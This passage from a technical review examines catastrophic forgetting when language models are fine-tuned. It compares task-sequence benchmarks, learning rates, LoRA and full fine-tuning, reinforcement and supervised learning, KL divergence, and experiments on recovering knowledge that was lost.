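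The form of the training answers probably explains part of the maths collapse. Two of the eight tasks are arithmetic, but their reference answers are bare numbers, so the model learns to answer without showing its working. Wang and colleagues tracked the reasoning score through the sequence and found that it rose after the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. They then added reasoning steps written by GPT-4 to the training answers. The model trained on these answers scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than one trained on the originals. It also saw only 500 examples per task, and they suggest the shorter training helped limit the damage.

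Results with replay suggest something similar. Mixing in a tenth of the earlier data, along with some general instruction examples, raised the smaller LLaMA model's final average on the eight tasks from 48.7% to 55.5% and eliminated average forgetting on those tasks. But the model still scored only 3.0% on GSM8K, so a model can retain the tasks in a sequence, on average, while losing an ability it had before training on them.

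A third experiment with models from this period used T0, an instruction-trained family with versions of 3 and 11 billion parameters. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained both versions on text simplification and then on other writing and question-answering tasks. Both models' loss on simplification rose during the later tasks. After 2,000 steps, the smaller model's loss was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on every task except simplification. They conclude that the smaller model had become no better at simplification than a model never trained on the task, but losses of the same order of magnitude can differ several-fold.

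### Newer models and the learning rate

Kleiman and colleagues also ran better-controlled experiments in which they updated all the parameters of a more recent model, Qwen3-1.7B. They repeated each run with several random seeds and tuned the learning rate on held-out data. One sequence had four classification tasks: encyclopaedia entries, product reviews, question topics and news topics. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning ended with an average accuracy of about 68% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and 77.4% at half that rate, with 4.7 points of forgetting. Anyone who tested only the higher rate would have attributed the loss of those roughly nine points to the task sequence.

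In another experiment, they trained the same model on mathematics and then on law. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 67.1% at the higher learning rate and to 70.9% at the lower one, while accuracy on the legal tests rose from 35% to 91% and 90% respectively. The equivalent sequence had reduced GSM8K accuracy to 0 in three older models, from 42% in Llama 2-7B, 38% in Pythia-2.8B and 60% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Those were single runs with a different test procedure, which also gave the original Qwen2.5 model a score of 0 before any fine-tuning. The scores therefore evidently depended on something besides mathematical ability, probably answer format.

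Newer models can still forget severely after fine-tuning on a single task. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, fully fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the narrow task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the new task rose from 81.9% to 89.0%, but MMLU fell from 65.9% to 25.5%, GSM8K from 79.2% to 7.5%, and the coding benchmark HumanEval from 59.1% to 0. Qwen2-7B did about as badly. A method that scales down the updates to selected weights reached 88.6% on the new task and kept GSM8K at 78.1%, so learning the task did not require such large losses.

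### Scores that collapse and return

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, repeated the TRACE sequence with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and reported the score on every earlier task after each new one. Three of the eight tasks show how irregular the losses were:

| After training on | Opinions in Chinese | Central-bank statements | Science questions |
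|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in Chinese | 56.6 | | |
| Central-bank statements | 37.9 | 71.3 | |
| Meeting summaries | 36.5 | 29.8 | |
| Python code | 44.1 | 37.1 | |
| Science questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Arithmetic, first set | 41.8 | 62.4 | 24.5 |
| Arithmetic, second set | 43.3 | 66.6 | 22.4 |
| German simplification | 45.9 | 56.4 | 23.9 |

Training on science questions reduced accuracy to zero on both classification tasks, one about Chinese opinions and the other about central banks. Training on arithmetic then restored most of the accuracy. The model could hardly have relearned either task from unrelated arithmetic problems, so it must have kept the knowledge even when its scores fell to zero.

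The scoring rules may explain this result. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), TRACE's official protocol counts a classification answer as correct only if the whole output matches the reference exactly, but for science questions it checks only the first character. A model that had just learned to follow each answer with an explanation could therefore choose the right class and still score zero. Even guessing among a handful of classes would score well above zero if the answers were in the right format, so the model was probably producing answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. Training on arithmetic, where answers have no explanations, would have restored the short form.

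The score on the science questions fell from 59.3% to 24.5% after the first arithmetic task and stayed near that level. The table can't show whether this was lost knowledge or another clash of formats that no later task reversed.

Zheng and colleagues also taught the same model ten sets of 1,000 facts, all in the same question format, so a change of format could not explain the forgetting. Accuracy on the first set fell from 99.8% to 82.2% after one further set, 48.7% after three and 21.2% by the end. The decline was almost continuous, with no collapse and rebound. The model forgot later sets more slowly, still answering 65% to 77% of the facts in each after three further sets. This conflicts with the simplest account of accumulated updates, in which updates in a constant direction make each new task more destructive than the last.

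### What happens between tests

Testing a model only at the end of each task can miss forgetting that happens during training, even if the model is tested on every task each time. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2023) tested image classifiers throughout training. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply just after each switch to a new task, then partly or fully recovered as training on that task continued. They called this temporary drop the stability gap. It appeared even with replay, so a method that seems to prevent forgetting when tested at the end of each task can still let accuracy on old tasks drop temporarily.

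The theory of small training steps explains why replay doesn't prevent the initial drop. The old loss has almost no gradient at its minimum, so the replayed examples contribute almost nothing to the first updates after the switch, and the new task determines the direction of those updates. The replayed examples produce a gradient large enough to push the old loss back down only after it has risen. In the earlier two-weight example, the first step of joint training from the old optimum is exactly the same as a step on the new task alone.

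Training without replay has no such correction. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with synthetic biographies, accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of training on the new task, then recovered to only about 20% over the remaining tens of thousands of steps.

De Lange and colleagues proposed recording the lowest accuracy that each old task reaches after the model has learned it. In Zheng and colleagues' TRACE results, the mean of these lowest scores was 31.5% for the seven tasks before the last one, compared with a mean final accuracy of 48.2%. The true minimums were probably lower, since the scores were measured only at the end of training on each task. The lowest score matters most when people use the model while its developer is still training it. A developer who releases only the finished model would care more about the final score, but would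 still need to know whether it depended on the choice of last task.

### Task order

Task order affects the result in at least two ways. Earlier tasks are followed by more training, so a task's score depends on its position as well as its content. The last task also has an especially strong effect on how the model answers. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) tested its method on two TRACE orders, the original and one that ends with the science questions. If Zheng and colleagues had stopped after the science questions, the final scores on both classification tasks would have been zero, and the sequence would have seemed to cause far more forgetting.

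Kleiman and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on mathematics, then on law and code in both orders. With code last, the model solved 14% of the coding problems but correctly answered only 30% of the questions about legal precedents. With law last, it correctly answered 73% of those questions but solved none of the coding problems. The mathematics score fell from 38% after the first stage to 1% or 0%. In a LoRA experiment on the four classification tasks, swapping the second and third tasks changed the final average by a point or less for each of the four methods tested to reduce forgetting. Order matters less when the tasks are similar and every answer is a short label.

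What the model learned just before a new task can matter even more. Qwen3-1.7B lost 4 to 8 points on GSM8K when it trained on law after mathematics. When Kleiman and colleagues trained the original model directly on law, its GSM8K score fell from 79.9% to 28.2%. The mathematics stage had lowered the score by about five points, but it somehow made the ability much more durable. When they asked the directly trained model for a worked solution, it answered in fewer than 20 tokens and scored only 12.9%. It had either lost the ability to write out its reasoning or no longer responded to that instruction.

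Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used only one task order. In Evron and colleagues' linear model, order alone can push forgetting close to its maximum, which limits how far either study's results can be generalized from one order to others.

### Why pretraining might protect a model

Mehta and colleagues found that pretrained models forget less than randomly initialised ones, and attributed this to the shape of the loss. Training from pretrained weights tended to end in a wider minimum on each task, which should reduce forgetting according to Mirzadeh and colleagues' bound. Li and Fang (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, found a similar link between flatness and forgetting in language models, and reduced forgetting with a training method that seeks flatter regions.

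Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared pretrained networks of different sizes on task sequences, mainly in image classification. Larger models forgot less, as did models pretrained on larger datasets. In larger pretrained models, the features of different classes were also closer to orthogonal, so training on one class should disturb the others less. Similarly, Doan and colleagues found that tasks interfere less when they share fewer directions.

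These results would suggest that forgetting becomes less of a problem as models grow. Luo and colleagues found the reverse between 1.1 and 7.1 billion parameters. Their forgetting score is the average percentage fall from the starting score, taken over the tests after each of the five tasks:

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU, before → after | MMLU forgetting | Reading, before → after | Reading forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
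| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8 |

### Starting scores

The MMLU trend is weak evidence about how model size affects forgetting. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and every model ended within about a point of that. The smallest model had only two points to lose before it reached chance, while the largest had eight. Luo and colleagues suggest that the higher starting scores of larger models may explain the trend.

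Reading comprehension is more informative because the larger models stayed above chance. These questions also have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The smallest model lost 81% of its initial advantage over guessing, the largest lost 66%, and the other two lost 71% and 73%. The larger models forgot somewhat less on this measure, although the same data showed the opposite trend when measured differently.

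A higher starting score gives a model more to lose, but it doesn't explain why a larger model would finish below a smaller one that started lower. In the TRACE experiments, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model began 8 points ahead of the smaller one on MMLU and finished 4.5 points behind it. On reasoning, it went from 9 points ahead to 11 behind. The larger Vicuna model also finished behind the smaller one on both tests. These are only two pairs of models, though, and they aren't fully independent, because the Vicuna models were fine-tuned from LLaMA-2.

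### Learning rates and the length of pretraining

Using the same learning rate for every model could make the trend with model size misleading. Luo and colleagues did this, but developers usually train larger models with lower rates, so a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. Halving the rate changed the result for a single Qwen3 model by nine points, which is as large as many of the reported differences between sizes. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each size and compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

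Learning rate also affects the evidence on longer pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A higher starting score can't explain this, because the comparison uses final scores rather than the drop from each starting score.

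Their smaller controlled experiments suggest that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to weight changes in general, and that the loss doesn't come only from a conflict between old and new data. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights, with no new task involved, reduced pretraining performance more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Tuning the learning rate could postpone the point at which more pretraining became harmful, but it didn't always remove the problem. Marek and colleagues found a similar pattern in very small models, where those with the longest pretraining could learn the least Spanish without losing English.

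This is consistent with the finding that pretraining helps. Mehta and colleagues compared pretrained weights with random ones, whereas Springer and colleagues compared long pretraining with longer pretraining. Early pretraining could make a model much more robust, and later pretraining could gradually make it more fragile. The papers also measured different losses. Mehta and colleagues looked at the minima that models reached on tasks within the sequence, and Springer and colleagues looked at abilities acquired in pretraining.

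The studies that disagree about size also show the same difference in measurement. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how well a model kept one fine-tuning task while learning another, whereas Luo and colleagues measured general abilities that none of the tasks taught. A larger model might need only small changes to separate two new tasks and keep both, but those changes could still damage something else it knew. The evidence fairly consistently favours pretraining over random initialisation. It does not establish whether larger language models lose more or less of their pretrained ability, because no experiment here varies size while controlling for learning rate, new-task performance and how far scores could fall.

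### How far benchmark sequences resemble real fine-tuning

Benchmark tasks are much narrower than most of the data that developers use to train general-purpose models. Each TRACE task repeats one kind of prompt and one kind of answer thousands of times, which pushes the model toward using that format for everything. Training on a mixture of varied tasks makes this less likely. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, training LLaMA-7B on a sequence of tasks lowered its accuracy on the humanities part of MMLU from 34.7% to 26.8%. When they added 10,000 general instruction examples to the training, accuracy ended at 30%.

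Format changes also make it hard to tell from a benchmark score how much knowledge a model has lost, because the same drop can mean different things at different points in training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, found that early declines during instruction tuning disappeared after brief training on ordinary web text, but later ones did not fully disappear.

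Most of these sequences also exclude old data, although a developer who trained the earlier tasks can often keep some. Kleiman and colleagues mixed 500 stored mathematics examples into Qwen3's law training, where they made up about 1% of the input tokens. GSM8K accuracy ended at 74.5%, almost the same as before the law training, compared with 70.9% without replay at the same learning rate. Law accuracy was only about 0.4 points lower with replay, so the model evidently could learn law without losing its mathematics. The replayed examples had more influence than their share of the input would suggest, because mathematical solutions are long and legal answers are short. They supplied about 11% of the tokens used to compute the loss.

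## Comparing training methods: full and low-rank updates, supervised and reinforcement learning

Most of the task sequences described so far used full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether a model forgets because every weight is free to change or because training on narrow data moves the model far from its pretrained state. Comparing training methods on the same data can separate these explanations if the models do equally well on the new task.

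### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on either code or mathematics. They trained some models on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, such as Python files and mathematical web pages, and others on a much smaller set of questions with answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with the coding test HumanEval and the school maths test GSM8K, and retention with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

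| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, ordinary text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, ordinary text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256 except where marked. The new-task scores are each method's best, while the general scores mostly come from late in training, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same pair of models.

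LoRA kept more general ability in every row, but it matched full fine-tuning on the new task only in the question-and-answer rows. On code questions, the rank-256 LoRA model solved as many problems as the fully fine-tuned model and forgot less. On ordinary code, LoRA learned less, but at any score both methods reached, full fine-tuning had forgotten more. LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics. On mathematical web text, the two methods forgot about the same amount for the same gain, and full fine-tuning then went on to score higher without forgetting more. On mathematical questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

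The choice of training data affected forgetting more than the choice of method. After full fine-tuning, general scores were 20 points lower with code questions than with mathematical web text, about twice the largest gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Yet even 16 passes through the code questions came to only about 1.2 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues note that the mathematical web text consists mainly of English sentences, so it is closer to what the model already knew.

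They also measured the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning made. A rank-16 change can alter a layer's output along only 16 directions. For training on ordinary code, they calculated how many directions were needed to account for 90% of the variation in each layer's weight change. After only 250 million tokens, that number was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training.

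This shows that full fine-tuning doesn't normally find low-rank solutions, but it doesn't show that the extra directions help the model learn or cause it to forget. Adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern, and the researchers point out that a low-rank solution may exist even when training doesn't find it.

### Forgetting as a function of fine-tuning loss

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, on either general instructions or recent news articles. He measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on encyclopaedia text, with the original model's predictions as the targets instead of the real next words. Accuracy can miss much of the change in a model. In one run, accuracy on science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%,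 but the model changed its answer to 33% of the questions.

Forgetting, $L_f$, rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss, $L_{ft}$, fell:

$$L_f \approx 2.05 - 1.73\,L_{ft} \quad\text{(instructions)}, \qquad L_f \approx 3.13 - 1.06\,L_{ft} \quad\text{(news)} .$$

The two lines accounted for 95% and 97% of the variation in forgetting. Results for all the ranks fell close to the same line, so a higher rank increased forgetting mainly by letting the model fit the new data better. Stopping early reduced forgetting only by giving up some of that fit.

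Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trainable parameters, $P$, and the number of training steps, $N$:

$$L_f \approx s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.04 on both datasets, while $\beta$ was between 0.10 and 0.15, so forgetting depended much less on the number of parameters than on the number of steps. With the fitted values, raising the rank from 8 to 256 trains 32 times as many parameters but adds only somewhat more forgetting than doubling the steps from 130 to 260. Full fine-tuning behaved much like LoRA at rank 2,500, which trains nearly as many parameters.

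Even rank-8 updates weakened safety training. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 24 after training on news and 16 after training on instructions.

These runs lasted only 260 steps on one model, so they don't show that the line still holds over the billions of tokens in Biderman and colleagues' experiments. The score also counts any change in prediction as forgetting, including a harmless change of style.

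### When LoRA forgets more

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of RoBERTa on six classification tasks and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting words in RoBERTa's pretraining text. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy on the tasks, but LoRA caused less forgetting in all six cases. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kalajdzievski's line, because models with equal accuracy can have different losses, for example when one is more confident in the same answers.

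LoRA's advantage depended on its settings. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate on one task, LoRA at high rates forgot more than full fine-tuning did. They traced this to a difference in how the two methods change a weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

in which each term responds to inputs along the direction $v_i$ and produces an output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest terms. LoRA often added strong new terms, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, pointing in directions unlike any of the pretrained ones. This is possible even though the pretrained directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

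Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more, but a high learning rate could have caused both. To test the intruders' effect directly, the researchers took a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained terms of similar strength made forgetting worse. A good part of LoRA's forgetting therefore came from changes much larger than the new task needed.

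They then trained RoBERTa on all six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. At every LoRA rank, performance on the earlier tasks fell more than with full fine-tuning, and it fell most at the lowest ranks. They retrained the output layer for each task before testing it, so the drop came from changes in the features. Each new task had added its own intruder dimensions.

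The methods started with equal performance on the first task, but they may not have learned the later ones equally well. Even so, the result shows that training fewer weights doesn't always protect earlier tasks.

Later work on LoRA also suggests that forgetting depends on the size and direction of the weight change. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA improved on its new task but lost substantial accuracy on the original model's abilities. A penalty on changes in sensitive directions reduced this drop by about four percentage points without lowering the rank. Stronger penalties made the model learn less of the new task, or learn it more slowly. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified attention model in which a low-rank change appears to cause forgetting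 only once it exceeds a certain size.

### Why a model's own outputs keep it close to its starting point

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of answers, even ones it was unlikely to give. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training. It can't reward an answer the model never generates, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

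Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first two are correct. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the other two in proportion, their probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14. If a supervised dataset always uses the second answer, training pushes its probability from 0.1 towards 1. Either way the model ends up always correct, but the supervised training changes its behaviour far more.

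Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a change. For an original distribution $p$ and a new one $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

If a model answers yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time before fine-tuning, and yes 60% of the time afterward, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09$. If it answers yes only 20% of the time afterward, the divergence is 0.83. The divergence is zero if the percentages don't change.

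The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If the fine-tuned model answers yes 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.43 with the original distribution first (forward KL) and 0.18 with the fine-tuned one first (reverse KL). Forward KL is larger here because the fine-tuned model almost never gives an answer that the original gave fairly often.

In the three-answer example, reverse KL is 0.36 for the model that kept both correct answers and 2.30 for the one that always gives the second. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that keeping the correct answers in their original proportions gives the lowest reverse KL of any distribution that is always correct. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions,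 so the proof explains why training tends towards that solution but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and six general benchmarks, so that they could compare forgetting at similar new-task performance. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting, and did worst on mathematics.

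The supervised answers for mathematics came from another model, DeepSeek R1, and those for science from GPT-4o. The comparison therefore changed the source of the answers as well as the training objective. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tried four methods on the science questions:

- GRPO, their main reinforcement-learning method, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones.
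- A simpler version that trains only on the model's own correct answers.
- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- SimPO, which uses fixed examples of both good and bad answers.

The simpler version behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers protected the old abilities, while penalising wrong answers made little difference.

In an experiment on the role of KL, a small network was trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then tested on how well it still classified pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different solutions were equally accurate. Forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and 52% to 55% for measures of feature change. In the language models, forward KL explained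 71%.

In the toy task, they also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions, then used those labels for supervised training. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Supervised learning can therefore preserve old abilities if its targets are close enough to what the model already does.

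The weak results for weight change fit poorly with the theory of small updates. One of the failed measures weighted each change by its estimated importance to the old task, much as the quadratic formula does, and still explained only 58%. KL seems to summarize the total change better, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they still can't explain why moving further on one task disrupts another.

They also compared supervised fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the science questions. Larger models began with better general abilities but lost a similar amount of them in reaching high accuracy on the new task. This is a better-controlled test of size than most of the task sequences, though it covers only one model family and one task.

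### A case where KL pointed the wrong way

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same Qwen model on science questions and examined its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They searched for a circuit, a subset of heads that could on its own account for the model's answers. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the new circuit contained about 52% of them, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The supervised model learned the new task faster but forgot more. The reinforcement-trained model had the larger KL divergence from the original, so in this experiment KL alone didn't predict which model would forget more.

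The conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues is less direct than it looks, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, whereas the earlier result concerns KL on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they tested the effect of adding a second stage of training, not a choice between two methods. When they grouped models by new-task score, the two methods preserved similar amounts of the circuit at low scores and different amounts at high ones. The models in each group had only roughly similar new-task scores.

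The circuit evidence is also limited. The researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, so the overlap doesn't directly measure how much of the machinery for older abilities survived. The original circuit contained about half of all the heads, and the supervised model's circuit included 52% of those, only slightly more than the 46% that a random set of the same size as the supervised model's circuit would include. The paper also gives no benchmark scores for the old abilities. It offers a plausible reason to look beyond KL, but one model and one task aren't enough to establish how the two are related.

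### Robot models that forgot almost nothing

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a sequence of five simulated tasks, such as moving a bowl onto a plate. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA, without replay or other protection against forgetting. Average success rose from 57% to 81%, with 0.3 points of forgetting. Success on tasks outside the sequence also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing the task order or the robot model made little difference, and forgetting stayed low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

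They then changed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Final success | Forgetting | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network instead of the large pretrained model | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are necessary. Their numbers support this best for reinforcement learning. We can calculate from the supervised model's final success rate and forgetting score that its success rate just after learning each of the first four tasks averaged at least 91%, so it learned them very well and later forgot them.

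By the same calculation, however, full fine-tuning averaged between 41% and 50% success just after training on each of those tasks, below the model's 57% average across the five tasks before this training. The small network also did far worse just after training than at the start. Both versions failed to learn the new tasks and also lost old ones, so neither comparison was between methods that performed equally well on the new tasks.

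The learning rate may explain the failure of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used the same rate with and without LoRA, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate for supervised training was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A rate chosen for LoRA could easily damage the model when applied to every weight.

A further comparison separates rank from size. The table gives the average rank of the weight changes and their nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of all the terms in the change:

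| Method | Average rank of the change | Size of the change | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 324.7 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

Rank-512 LoRA changed the weights in almost as many directions as full fine-tuning did, yet caused almost no forgetting. A simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues emphasise is that full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times more in total. Repeating full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate could have tested this. Hu and colleagues emphasise that full fine-tuning changed some layers much more than others.

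### What the word "full" explains

Updating every weight doesn't by itself cause severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made full-rank changes to the weights, just as supervised fine-tuning did, but caused far less forgetting. In their experiments, reinforcement learning left some weights unchanged only because low-precision numbers rounded the smallest updates to zero. At higher precision, all the weights changed and performance stayed the same. This counts against earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning protects a model by leaving most weights unchanged.

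Restricting the trainable weights doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. Kalajdzievski trained only the top three layers of Llama 2, which have about as many weights as a rank-256 LoRA correction, and the model forgot more than the line for LoRA predicted at the same fine-tuning loss. LoRA itself causes more forgetting when it also trains the output layer.

Full fine-tuning removes a limit on how the model can change, but how much the model forgets depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how far the new answers are from those it would have given. LoRA often keeps the change smaller, which probably explains its advantage on code, but a high learning rate or a series of merged corrections can reverse that advantage. In the controlled experiments, the source of the training answers had a larger and more consistent effect than the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA,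 although released models show similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement learning. No experiment here compares full fine-tuning with LoRA over a long sequence of tasks while tuning both learning rates and matching performance on every new task, so the separate effect of updating all the weights remains unmeasured over long sequences, where forgetting matters most.

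## Recovery experiments: whether lost knowledge is erased or hidden

When a fine-tuned model stops answering a question correctly, training may have erased the answer, or the weights may still hold it although the model no longer produces it. The second case is called loss of access, or spurious forgetting. The TRACE scores that fell to zero and came back after arithmetic training were a strong hint of it. Recovery experiments try to bring the answer back without teaching it again.

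### How a recovery test works

The usual test is to retrain a copy of the failing model on some of the old items and check it on the others. Suppose a model knew the birthplaces of 1,000 people and now gets nearly all of them wrong. If retraining on 500 of them makes it get the other 500 right again, those answers must still have been in the weights, because the retraining data didn't include them.

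This argument fails if the model could work out the tested answers from the retraining data. Researchers therefore often use invented people with randomly chosen details. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) calls such facts atomic, meaning that none follows from the others. Skills don't meet this condition. Retraining on some arithmetic problems teaches a method that also works on the rest, so a rise in accuracy there could be new learning rather than recovery.

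Zheng and colleagues define forgetting as spurious if performance on task A falls after training on task B, but is restored by further training on data that share no knowledge with either task. The definition requires only that one such dataset exist, so a failure to restore performance with a particular dataset can't show that the knowledge is gone.

### Retraining on half of the old questions

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, and then on questions and answers about people from the same group. This second stage taught the model to answer questions but gave it no new facts. Finally, they trained it on the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who were absent from its earlier training data.

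This last stage cut accuracy on the old questions to about 10% within 150 steps. At checkpoints throughout training, the researchers retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half stayed near 100% during the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of training on the new people, whereas a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero.

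The falling curve shows the probability that the model gave to the first token of the right answer, while the recovery curve counts only complete right answers. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the model scored only 11% on complete answers at the end without retraining.

The result held under two optimisers and a range of learning rates, although lower rates delayed the collapse. With AdamW, the collapse came after about 200 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and after about 1,000 steps at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The result did depend on how much the model had to learn, and the model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

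The experiment retrained the model on half of the old question set, which is a lot of data, so it shows that the facts survived but not that they were easy to reach. Simpler ways of undoing the damage did much worse. Subtracting a scaled-down copy of the weight changes made early in the new training could raise old-task accuracy to only 23% while keeping new-task accuracy above 99%. Removing the average direction of the initial collapse from later updates gave at most 13%, perhaps because that direction varied considerably between runs. Freezing the bottom layers during the new training helped more than either method.

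Recovery can take much less retraining than this. Zheng and colleagues also found that a very small amount restored nearly all of a chat model's lost safety behaviour. Sometimes no retraining is needed. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt brought lost abilities back. Changing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can't have relearned anything through training.

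### Facts that return while training continues

Palit and colleagues found a case where the training that hid the old facts also brought some of them back. They again used invented people, but controlled which answers the old and new facts shared. For each attribute, such as hometown, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B only from the second. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, until it could reproduce every fact about both groups. Then they trained it on facts about 500 new people, without any of the old data.

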